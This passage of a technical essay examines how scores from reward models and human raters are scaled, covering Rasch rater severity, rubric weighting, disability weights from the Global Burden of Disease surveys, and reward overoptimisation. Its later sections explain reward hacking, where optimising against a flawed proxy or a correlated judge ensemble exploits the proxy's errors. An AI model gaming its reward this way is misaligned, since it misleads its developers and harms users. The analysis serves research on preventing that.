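| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

The gains are large on RewardBench but small or absent on PPE-P, and they may have little to do with fixing the scale. The datasets didn't record whether replies were acceptable, so Fang and colleagues had a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for the results in the table) score the replies, and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores. The anchored model was therefore trained on extra labels from a capable language model, which the other two models did not have. A fairer comparison would give all three the same extra labels.

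These thresholds also don't have the meaning that human anchors would. A reply above the upper threshold is in the top quarter of a particular dataset by a machine's judgement, but a pharmacist could still find it unacceptable. The method would work with human answers, and might not need very many. In a test with smaller models, half of the anchor labels were nearly as useful as all of them.

### Harsh and lenient raters

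Anchors don't help much if raters apply them differently. Suppose a harsh pharmacist passes reply X 38% of the time, and a lenient one passes reply Y 62% of the time. Y may still be the worse reply, because its higher pass rate could be due to the lenient rater.

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates the quality of what people rate from the difficulty of the questions about it. Its many-facet version adds the severity of the rater. For a question with two answers, pass and fail,

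log-odds of a pass = θ − δ − α,

where θ is the quality of the reply, δ the difficulty of the question and α the severity of the rater. Let δ be 0, and let the harsh pharmacist's severity be 1 and the lenient one's −1. The two pass rates then put X at 0.5 and Y at −0.5, so X is better.

Estimating the pharmacists' severities requires some overlap in the replies they rate. If both also rate X, the lenient one should pass it 82% of the time and the harsh one 38%, a difference of 2 in log-odds. The model predicts the same difference on every other reply they share, so the developer can test it against those ratings. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a failure of this test as information about the raters or questions, rather than adding terms to the model until it fits.

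The Rasch model is closely related to Bradley–Terry. If a rater passes only one of two replies, the odds that it is X are

[P(X passes) / P(X fails)] × [P(Y fails) / P(Y passes)] = e^(θ(X) − θ(Y)).

The rater's severity and the question's difficulty cancel, which leaves the Bradley–Terry formula. Harsh and lenient raters can therefore contribute to the same scale.

Many questions have more than two possible answers. For these, the model gives the log-odds of each answer k against the one just below it as θ − δ − α − τₖ, where τₖ is the threshold for that step. Each threshold should be higher than the last. If one isn't, the answer between the two steps is never the most likely one, however good the reply is, and the scale has more points than people use.

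*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used this model to compare nine language models with human raters. In the human data, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments between them by answering ten questions, which ranged from whether a comment was respectful to whether it supported genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol held fixed the human scores for 70 of the comments and the difficulty of each question, and estimated only the language models' severities and thresholds. All nine were more likely to call comments hateful than the median person was.

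The shared scale is only approximate. A developer can't just subtract a model's usual severity and treat its ratings like human ones, because the size of the correction depends on the question and the comment. When Sachdeva and Boudol let severity vary by question, it differed significantly from the model's usual severity in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. All nine models were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than their other answers would predict, and mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. They all had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly less likely to give hateful ratings.

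Measuring only agreement would have missed some of these problems. Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. Its scores for the comments correlated at 0.916 with those from the human scale, but it placed the most severe questions much further apart. The models agreed well with each other about violence, even though the thresholds for that question were out of order.

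The Rasch model can only measure severity relative to other raters. If every pharmacist passes too many replies, their severities still average zero by convention, and the model can still fit perfectly. The model also corrects for a harsh rater's severity, even though she may be harsh because she knows more about the medicine.

### Criteria with unequal gaps

Different criteria can also fail to share a scale. Suppose an AI judge scores replies on three criteria, and the developer takes the average:

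| Criterion | Average score when met | Average score when not met | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Clear wording | 9 | 1 | 8 |

A clumsy reply with the correct dose and the advice about doctors averages (6 + 6 + 1)/3 = 4.33, while a clear reply with the wrong dose and no advice about doctors averages (4 + 4 + 9)/3 = 5.67. The weights are equal, but clarity affects the average four times as much as the dose does because the judge uses a wider range of scores for clarity.

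Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, split the difference between two replies' average scores into three parts:

- the average gap times the difference in the number of criteria met, divided by the number of criteria
- the effect of unequal gaps
- the remaining variation in the judge's scores.

In the example, the average gap is 4 and the clumsy reply meets one more criterion, so the first part raises its score relative to the other reply by 4/3 = 1.33. The unequal gaps lower its relative score by 2.67. The example has no remaining variation, so the clumsy reply scores 1.33 lower overall.

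One remedy, rescaling the criteria, can make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion so that its average score was 0 for replies that failed it and 1 for replies that met it. They used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. With one judge and dataset, the share of groups of replies ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

This is partly because rescaling also magnifies errors. If the judge's scores are typically off by 1 point, dividing by a gap of 8 makes the error 0.125, while dividing by a gap of 2 makes it 0.5. A small gap may mean the judge can hardly tell whether a reply meets the criterion, in which case it makes sense to give that criterion less influence. Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one criterion can separate two replies, and report better rankings than with the other methods they tried.

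The "correct" ranking counts how many criteria each reply meets, so it treats a wrong dose and clumsy wording as equally serious. A developer who considers one worse than the other has to weight the criteria, then check that unequal gaps between scores haven't changed those weights.

Statistical models can't supply those weights. *RUBRIC REWARDS FROM ITEM RESPONSE THEORY* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) extends the Rasch approach by giving each criterion a discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with a reply's overall quality. In the logistic version, a reply's rank depends on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria it meets, so a criterion counts for more if it reveals more about that single shared quality. Giving the correct dose may reveal little about whether a reply is well written, and could therefore get a low weight even though it matters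 most to the patient.

### First reactions and considered judgements

If a hurried pharmacist chooses a refusal over an answer with the wrong dose 88% of the time, a reward model that predicts 88% has no calibration error for this pair. If she looked up the dose and then chose the refusal every time, the same prediction would be 12 points too low.

John Rawls used "considered judgements" to mean those that people make when they are likely to judge well, for example when they are calm and have nothing to gain. To test scores against such judgements, a developer can have people judge a sample of replies quickly, then give them a reference book, the best arguments on each side and more time, and have them judge the sample again. The developer fits the scores to the quick judgements and measures the calibration error against the later ones. This is expensive, but the developer could learn from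 a few hundred replies which kinds of judgement change.

Reward models trained on users' reactions can learn to score proper refusals too low. Peng and colleagues used users' next messages to label about 186,000 replies, and noticed that people often complained when an assistant had rightly refused a request. They used another language model to find these cases and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. Their smaller reward model scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of the relevant test pairs with the correction, but in only 28.5% without it.

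But the correction also lowered the reward model's accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful reply was the right one, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrected labels seem to have made the model score refusals higher in general, including bad ones. The correction also used a language model, rather than the users themselves, to identify unjustified complaints, so the new labels reflect that model's criteria for a good refusal.

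Careful thought may not lead people to a single judgement. Two pharmacists could read the same evidence in different orders and settle on different scores for a refusal, and a persuasive interviewer can change people's answers without improving them. We can trust judgements more if they stay the same after people hear arguments from several sides, but we still have to decide when people have thought for long enough.

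### What chess has and values lack

A chess engine can evaluate a position by estimating its probability of winning from there. If it wins only 550 of 1,000 games from positions it evaluates at 70%, those evaluations are too high for opponents of that strength, even if every grandmaster agrees with them.

No observable result can confirm that a wrong dose is 2.5 times as bad as a refusal. Counting how many users fell ill and how many waited a day for treatment would not establish how many days of waiting are as bad as one illness. We can check that only by asking people for more judgements.

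The expected score of a refusal depends partly on factual estimates, such as the chance that users will guess a dose. A developer can at least check these estimates against what users do, just as a chess programmer can check scores against the results of games. Only the value of each outcome is then left to judgement.

Further judgements can expose a mistake, such as a score that a pharmacist gives up once she knows the facts, but they are less likely to expose a bias that everyone shares. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores were systematically low for references to some groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. Making the question negative also changed the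 scores in a way that resembles framing effects in people.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores may be a side effect of training models to be harmless. For example, annotators who reject insulting replies could teach a reward model to give low scores to any mention of the groups being insulted. The ten models also differed considerably, so some of the distortions probably come from how developers built them. But if the annotators are biased, a model that copies their bias will predict their choices well, so testing it on more of their choices won't reveal the bias.

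A developer can test for this bias with pairs of replies that differ only in the group they mention. If people think carefully about a pair and find the replies equally good, their scores should be equal. The test fails if everyone the developer asks has the same prejudice and keeps it after reflection, so the developer should also ask members of the groups in question.

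## Disability weights: a scale built from public judgements

Health researchers have fitted scores to the judgements of tens of thousands of people. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, gives every health state a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). A higher weight is worse, so subtracting the weight from 1 gives a value score.

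The study needs these weights to add illnesses to deaths. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020) explains the calculation. In the simplest version, researchers multiply the number of people in a health state by its weight. If 100,000 people are blind and blindness has a weight of 0.187, together they lose 18,700 years of healthy life each year. Researchers then add the years of life lost to early death. The total makes sense only if both ends of the scale, and the distances between weights, have a meaning. For example, living for 20 years in a state with a weight of 0.05 counts as the same loss as dying one year early.

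A panel of ten medical experts scored 483 conditions for the disability weights published in 1996, according to *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014). Critics often objected to relying on health professionals, and for the 2010 round the researchers asked the public instead.

### From a question to a weight

Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) produced weights for 220 health states in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. Groups of experts first helped write a short description of each state in everyday language. The descriptions covered the main symptoms and what the person could no longer do, usually without naming the disease. Those for the household interviews had at most 35 words.

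A computer then picked two states at random. Respondents read about two imaginary people, one in each state, and said which person was healthier. In the household interviews, each respondent compared 15 pairs and imagined that both conditions would last for life.

The researchers fitted scores to 379,492 of these answers with a probit regression, the simplest version of Thurstone's model. The model uses how often people agree to infer the distances between states. The scores have no fixed zero or unit, so they can't show how far any state is from full health or from death.

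A second kind of question, called population health equivalence, supplies that information. Respondents compare two health programmes and say which produced the greater overall benefit to the population's health. The first prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The second prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems matching one of the descriptions. If someone finds the programmes equally good when the second prevents 5,000 cases, they are treating each case as a fifth as bad as a death, so the implied weight is 0.2.

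Respondents to one version of the web survey answered such questions about 30 of the states. The researchers estimated weights for these states and fitted a straight line between the log-odds of the weights and the probit scores:

ln[w / (1 − w)] = a + b · s,

where w is the weight and s is the probit score, with higher scores for less healthy states. They then used the line to place all 220 states on the scale.

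To follow blindness through these steps with invented scores, suppose that a mild reference state scores 0, blindness 0.64 and a severe reference state 2. Under the probit model, people would judge someone in the mild state healthier than a blind person 74% of the time, and a blind person healthier than someone in the severe state 91% of the time. Suppose also that the programme questions give the mild state a weight of 0.1 (log-odds −2.20) and the severe state a weight of 0.5 (log-odds 0). The line through these two points has a = −2.20 and b = 1.10, so the log-odds for blindness are −2.20 + 1.10 × 0.64 = −1.49, and the weight is about 0.18.

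The last step allows for differences between surveys. The researchers simulated many values spread around the log-odds, turned each one into a weight and took the average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this raises the weight for blindness to about 0.195, the figure Salomon and colleagues published.

The programme questions determine only a and b. The relative positions of the states therefore depend on how often people agreed about who was healthier, and on the assumption of a straight line. That assumption matters most for mild conditions. The second programme never prevents more than 10,000 cases, so a single answer can show that someone's weight for a condition is below 0.1, but not how far below. Yet 58 of the 220 weights were below 0.05.

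### The 2010 and 2013 rounds

The 2010 round included 13,902 people in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 people from 167 countries in an open web survey. Each survey's scores correlated at 0.9 or higher with the scores from all the answers combined, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues concluded that people in very different societies largely agree about which conditions are worse for health.

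This is good evidence about how people compare illnesses with each other, but it doesn't extend to how they compare illness with death. Only the web survey included the programme questions, and 93% of its respondents had higher education. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal conditions. They add that the short descriptions may have exaggerated the agreement by leaving out details that people would have judged differently.

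Some weights changed greatly from those the World Health Organization had used for 2004. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.195 and for infertility from 0.18 to about 0.01, while for untreated epilepsy it rose from 0.15 to 0.42.

*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added answers from 30,660 people in four European countries and estimated 235 weights. For the 185 states whose descriptions had not changed, the new weights correlated with the old ones at 0.992. A high correlation was expected because the new estimates reused all the old answers and the old programme questions.

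The effects of new wording are more informative. The original description of severe hearing loss didn't mention difficulties in communicating and relating to other people, and that of spinal injury left out incontinence. Adding these details changed several weights:

| Health state | 2010 | 2013, with a new description |
|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.296 |
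| Spinal cord injury at the neck, treated | 0.369 | 0.589 |
| Depression, mild episode | 0.159 | 0.145 |

For 100,000 people with treated spinal injuries below the neck, the estimated annual loss rises from 4,700 to 29,600 healthy years, although their health has not changed. The new wording probably caused most of this increase, because the weights for unchanged descriptions moved much less. A disability weight is therefore a judgement of a description, and it applies to patients only if the description fits them.

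Adding a detail can also bias the answers. The 2010 descriptions of drug dependence mentioned the drug use, something the researchers otherwise avoided doing, and opioid dependence got a weight of 0.641. Salomon and colleagues suspected that moral disapproval had raised such weights.

Duration made little difference to the scores. Some respondents imagined both conditions lasting a week and others imagined them lasting a lifetime, and the two groups' scores correlated at 0.981. Individual respondents were less consistent. When the fifteenth question repeated the first, 71% of the 7,810 respondents gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

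### Trouble with the second question

The surveys in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden also produced a separate set of European weights. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) reports that the comparisons worked well in all four countries. Correlations between any two countries' scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.944.

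The programme questions worked badly. People should be much more likely to choose the second programme when it prevents 10,000 cases than when it prevents 1,500. The share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among respondents with the least education, and by 19 among those with the most. The answers also varied little with how serious the illness was. Haagsma and colleagues think that many respondents answered at random, which would pull every share towards 50%. The GBD's web volunteers had given more discriminating answers, perhaps because they were more educated and interested enough in the subject to take part.

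The European researchers therefore discarded these answers and fitted a curve from their probit scores to the GBD 2010 weights. Their scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in the log-odds of those weights, which supports the earlier comparisons. But the method takes the position of death from the GBD, so agreement between the two sets can't confirm that position. The 2013 round also used the 2010 answers for its anchor.

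In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) surveyed 3,994 Dutch people in June 2023 and anchored their weights on the GBD 2013 set. All these weights therefore rely, directly or indirectly, on one group of web volunteers to compare health states with death. A mistake in that group's answers would carry over to every set, however many people answered the other questions.

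The following table gives some weights that stayed similar and some that moved:

| Health state | GBD 2010 | GBD 2013 | Four-country study | Dutch study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild loss of distance vision | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Severe heart failure | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.283 |
| Moderate multiple sclerosis | 0.445 | 0.463 | 0.469 | 0.286 |
| Metastatic cancer | 0.484 | 0.451 | 0.358 | 0.473 |
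| AIDS without antiretroviral treatment | 0.547 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.510 |
| Kidney failure, on dialysis | 0.573 | 0.571 | 0.487 | 0.556 |

The Dutch and four-country studies ranked their 140 shared states in much the same order (rank correlation 0.942), but 76 of the Dutch weights (54%) fell outside the four-country study's 95% uncertainty intervals. Haagsma and Charalampous conclude that Dutch people's views of health differ from those of other Europeans.

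That may be right, since Dutch respondents already stood out somewhat in the earlier comparisons. But the Dutch researchers had also revised some descriptions, and the 2013 round showed how much this can matter. The four-country intervals were also narrow. The interval for metastatic cancer ran from 0.317 to 0.417, which excludes the Dutch weight of 0.473, while the GBD 2010 interval of 0.330 to 0.643 includes it. By that looser standard, 82% of the four-country weights agreed with the GBD's.

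### Changing the anchor

In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (2016), Ock, Ahn and colleagues tried to avoid the programme questions by adding "full health" and "being dead" to the states that people compared. They surveyed 2,728 people in person and 3,188 on the web, and produced weights in four ways. The first two used the comparisons, one anchored by full health and death and the other by programme questions. The third used ratings from 0 to 100, and the fourth used standard gambles between full health and immediate death.

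| Health state | GBD 2010 | Comparisons, with death included | Comparisons and programmes | Ratings | Standard gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild episode of infectious disease | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.208 |
| Ear pain | 0.018 | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.353 | 0.202 |
| Moderate angina | 0.066 | 0.344 | 0.287 | 0.344 | 0.296 |
| Metastatic cancer | 0.484 | 0.596 | 0.346 | 0.607 | 0.242 |
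| Terminal illness, with medication | 0.508 | 0.733 | 0.376 | 0.637 | 0.443 |

The two methods that used comparisons put these five states in the same order but gave them very different weights. Terminal illness was 6.6 times as bad as a mild infection when death was one of the options, 1.6 times as bad with the programme questions, and about 100 times as bad in the GBD's weights. Losing one year of life was equivalent to living with a mild infection for 9 years with death among the options, just over 4 years with the programme questions, and 200 years on the GBD's scale.

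With the programme questions, all the Korean weights fell between 0.2 and 0.5. Random answers could explain this narrow range, as in the four-country study, because they make the weights for mild and severe conditions more similar.

The ranking changes more when the question changes than when the anchor does. Standard gambles ranked metastatic cancer below moderate angina, and their weights correlated with the GBD's at only 0.574, compared with about 0.80 for the two comparison methods. Part of the reason may be a lack of data. Each person did three standard gambles, spread over 256 states, so each state had about 32 gambles. In the comparisons, each state appeared nearly 700 times.

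Ock and colleagues preferred the method with death among the options, partly because it spread the states most evenly along the scale. An even spread is convenient but doesn't show that the weights are right, because most conditions might really be mild. Respondents also have to judge whether a living person is healthier than a dead one. Nearly everyone should say yes, so the size of the gap between death and the other states depends on mistakes or on respondents who interpret the question differently. The method is simpler than the GBD's, but it probably doesn't measure the distance to death any better.

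### Less healthy or worse off

Respondents judged which person was healthier, and many people would answer differently if asked whose life was going better. In the 2010 weights, profound intellectual disability has a lower weight (0.157) than acute low back pain (0.269). Haagsma and colleagues suggest that respondents may not have thought of some conditions as illnesses. This might also explain part of the fall in the weight for blindness, since a blind person can be healthy in the ordinary sense.

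The GBD researchers deliberately asked about health rather than well-being. How much a condition harms someone's life depends on family, income and public services, so the same loss of health may cause less hardship in a country with disability insurance. Salomon and colleagues therefore expected judgements of health to be more universal than judgements of well-being. They also argue that governments give health a special status, citing 135 national constitutions that mention health or a right to it.

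This is a good defence of the weights as measures of lost health. It is less convincing when governments use the totals to decide which services to fund, which is one of their main purposes. A minister choosing between help for blind people and treatment for back pain presumably wants to know how much each would improve people's lives, and the weights were not meant to measure that. The programme questions make the weights even harder to interpret, because respondents who compare deaths with disabilities may well think about how good the lives are, even if the question mentions only health. The scale could therefore combine judgements about health with judgements about quality of life.

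### States worse than death

Some people would rather die than live in certain conditions, but a scale that ends at 1 can't represent this. In the GBD's programme questions, the second programme always prevents at least 1,500 cases. Someone who thinks a condition is worse than death will choose the second programme every time, but so will someone who would give the condition a weight of 0.8. The formula for the weights also never produces a number above 1.

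In the Korean standard gambles, people first said whether they considered the condition worse than being dead. If they did, Ock and colleagues set its utility to 0, the same as death. Suppose four people's utilities for a condition are 0.4, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6. The average is 0, which gives a weight of 1. Replacing the negative utilities with 0 raises the average to 0.2 and lowers the weight to 0.8. Cutting off the scale at 0 therefore makes the worst conditions look better than people consider them, even when people on average don't rate them worse than death.

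Ending the scale at 1 would be justified if the weights measured only health, because a dead person has no health left to lose and so no state could be worse than death. But in a standard gamble, people say what they would choose for themselves, and they can sensibly prefer death to a very painful life. The limit is therefore harder to defend in the Korean gambles than in the GBD's comparisons. It also matters more for decisions about severe pain or end-of-life care than for most of the GBD's 220 states, none of which had an average weight above 0.76.

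### Patients and the public

People who have a condition often rate it as less bad than the general public does, although Haagsma and colleagues note in their review that other researchers dispute this. If the difference is real, the public may imagine the condition wrongly, or patients may have got used to it.

Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that patients know best what their condition is like, but give two reasons for not relying on them. A patient usually knows one condition well and has to guess about the others, which is a problem because the method relies on comparing conditions. Patients who have adapted to their condition may also underestimate how much health they have lost. The case for asking the public is partly democratic, since the weights help guide public spending.

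The first reason is stronger than the second, though both have limits. Someone who has adapted to losing a leg may underestimate the health they lost but accurately report how good their life is now, so whether adaptation is a source of error depends on what the weights are supposed to measure. The democratic argument supports giving everyone a say about priorities, but having a say doesn't make people well informed about conditions they have never had. The hearing-loss weights suggest that the public relies heavily on what a description mentions, and deaf people are best placed to say whether deafness is isolating.

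The judgements of doctors and other health professionals can differ from the public's, so they don't settle what the weights should be. In a Zimbabwean study that the review covers, health professionals' rankings correlated with the public's at only 0.32. In Burkina Faso, medical experts gave five of nine conditions significantly lower weights than the public did.

*Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) offers an alternative for injuries that doesn't rely on a short description of a typical case. It uses reports from 29,770 injured people, who described their own health with a standard questionnaire called EQ-5D. However, researchers usually turn EQ-5D answers into a single score using values from the general public, so other people still decide how bad the patients' health is.

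## What happens when the score is maximised

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of many options. In best-of-n sampling, for example, an assistant writes n replies to a question, say 100, and sends the user the one with the highest score. Even if the reward model's errors average zero over all possible replies, it will tend to overrate the reply it ranks first, because an error in a reply's favour makes that reply more likely to come first.

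### The best of 100 replies

Let each reply's score be U = V + X, where V is the reply's true value (the score a careful pharmacist would give it) and X is the reward model's error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of n draws from a standard normal curve averages

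n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. This is half the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws, for which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the formula. For 100 draws it is 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Because true values and errors vary equally, each supplies half of a high score on average. The winning reply is therefore worth only about 1.77.

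| Number of replies | Highest score | True value of that reply | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A longer search still finds better replies in this case, but it also increases the overstatement.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem in decision analysis and proposed a Bayesian correction. In the normal case, the expected true value of a reply with score U is

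U · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

with scores measured from the average reply. Here that means halving every score, which doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change if some scores are more reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2. The correction needs an interval scale, but the zero can be anywhere because the average reply serves as the reference point.

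Smith and Winkler (2007) note in a correction to their figures that the expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. The right adjustment also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that, in randomised experiments, the best method for estimating the winner's value can differ from the best method for minimising lost value.

### Rare but enormous errors

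These results depend on very large errors being extremely rare. Under the normal curve, a true value and an error both above 5 are about ten billion times as likely as an error above 10. A score of 10 is therefore good evidence of high value.

Now suppose that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ when x is large. The chance of an error above 10 is 1 in 1,000, while the chance that the true value and the error are both above 5 is about 1 in 440 million. So nearly every reply that scores 10 does so because of its error, and is probably about as good as an average reply.

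A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of replies scoring above it returns to that of an ordinary reply. If the independent errors instead have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

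They also examined the score distributions of two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 replies from a chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random text were harder to classify. When they searched for text with an extreme score, the highest score they found was about 1.9 points above the average reply.

Light-tailed errors don't ensure that the replies with the highest scores have high true values if the errors depend on the true values. Suppose that replies with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a mean of zero and a variance of 4, and all other replies have no error. The errors average zero at every true value, but nearly all replies with very high scores have true values between −1 and 1.

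### Replies unlike any that people judged

Normally, a higher score means a higher expected true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that this stops being true when optimisation goes far enough. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

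Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / P₀(y)],

where P₀(y) is the probability of reply y before optimisation and P(y) is its probability afterwards. For best-of-n sampling, this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score was approximately

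- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then made accurate predictions up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

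Ordinary selection error can't explain why the gold score falls, because in the normal case it only makes the true value rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. Suppose annotators compared replies of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they mentioned side effects. A reward model could learn to reward length and give its highest score to a 3,000-word reply in which the user can't find the dose. Even if its errors average zero on the replies people judged, they could be large on much longer ones. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that errors and true values are not independent, since the reward models they examined seemed to have light tails.

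The experiments probably left out part of the problem, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition, whereas people sometimes choose a reply that only looks good. Optimising against a proxy trained on people's choices can exploit mistakes in those choices as well as the proxy's own errors.

### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of possible replies are independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which the developer selects without knowing anything about the values. The starting policy also ignores value. They prove that no policy with an average KL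 divergence of at most K from the starting policy can raise the average true value by more than

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from M follows from counting replies. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The limit from K is similar, because choosing the best of n replies gives a KL divergence of roughly ln n. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, even if the annotators' choices are noisy.

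If p is 1%, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5σ and a million allow at most 4.5σ. The theorem suggests increasing K in line with ln(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit on the gain.

However, the limit levels off as K grows, so it doesn't explain why gold scores fall. The theorem also treats replies outside the comparisons as completely unknown, whereas a real reward model is useful because it can generalise to new replies. The number p represents this generalisation only crudely.

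To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 replies to each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any amount of optimisation. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when the labels were noisy.

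This is good evidence that extra data bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, and each fit used only ten models. Larger datasets always covered more prompts, so variety as well as the number of comparisons may explain the benefit. The gold scores didn't follow a normal curve, and no people judged the replies. A developer without a gold model can't see where the peak is.

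### Several judges with the same fault

Averaging several reward models should help if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when the mistakes overlap. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

As J grows, this approaches ρσ², so extra judges can't remove the shared part of the error. For the best of 100 replies in the normal case, with σ = 1:

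| Judges | Correlation of errors | Highest mean score | True value of that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Four | 0 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| Four | 0.5 | 3.20 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 3.07 | 2.05 |

Averaging the judges' scores is valid only if they have a common unit. It doesn't matter if one judge scores every reply to a prompt higher by the same amount, because this doesn't change which reply has the highest average.

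Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they share. If four reward models learned from annotators who overlooked wrong doses, they may all give a confident wrong answer a high score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't show whether the judges share an error. If we raise our estimate of a reply's true value and lower our estimate of every judge's error by the same amount, the new estimates fit the scores just as well.

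A developer therefore needs an outside check, such as a pharmacist. But the pharmacist's mistakes would look like an error shared by all the judges, because each judge's apparent error is the difference between its score and hers. Two pharmacists whose mistakes are independent can solve this. The developer multiplies a judge's difference from one pharmacist by its difference from the other, then averages the products, which cancels out the pharmacists' mistakes. Independent checks may be hard to find, though. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside AI judges, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

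Another experiment used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. A small language model had written the answers, and at least one was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems. No other way of combining the scores was reliably better. The mean beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of the chosen answer by less. These results support using several judges, but the panel was still a poor guide because it missed a correct answer on most of the problems that had one.

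### What the remedies assume

Developers can limit the damage in several ways, which rely on different assumptions and need different things from the scale.

| Remedy | Main assumption | What it needs from the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to a reference policy | The policy's usual replies are acceptable, and enormous errors are extremely rare among them | Order for best-of-n; an interval scale with a fixed unit for a KL penalty |
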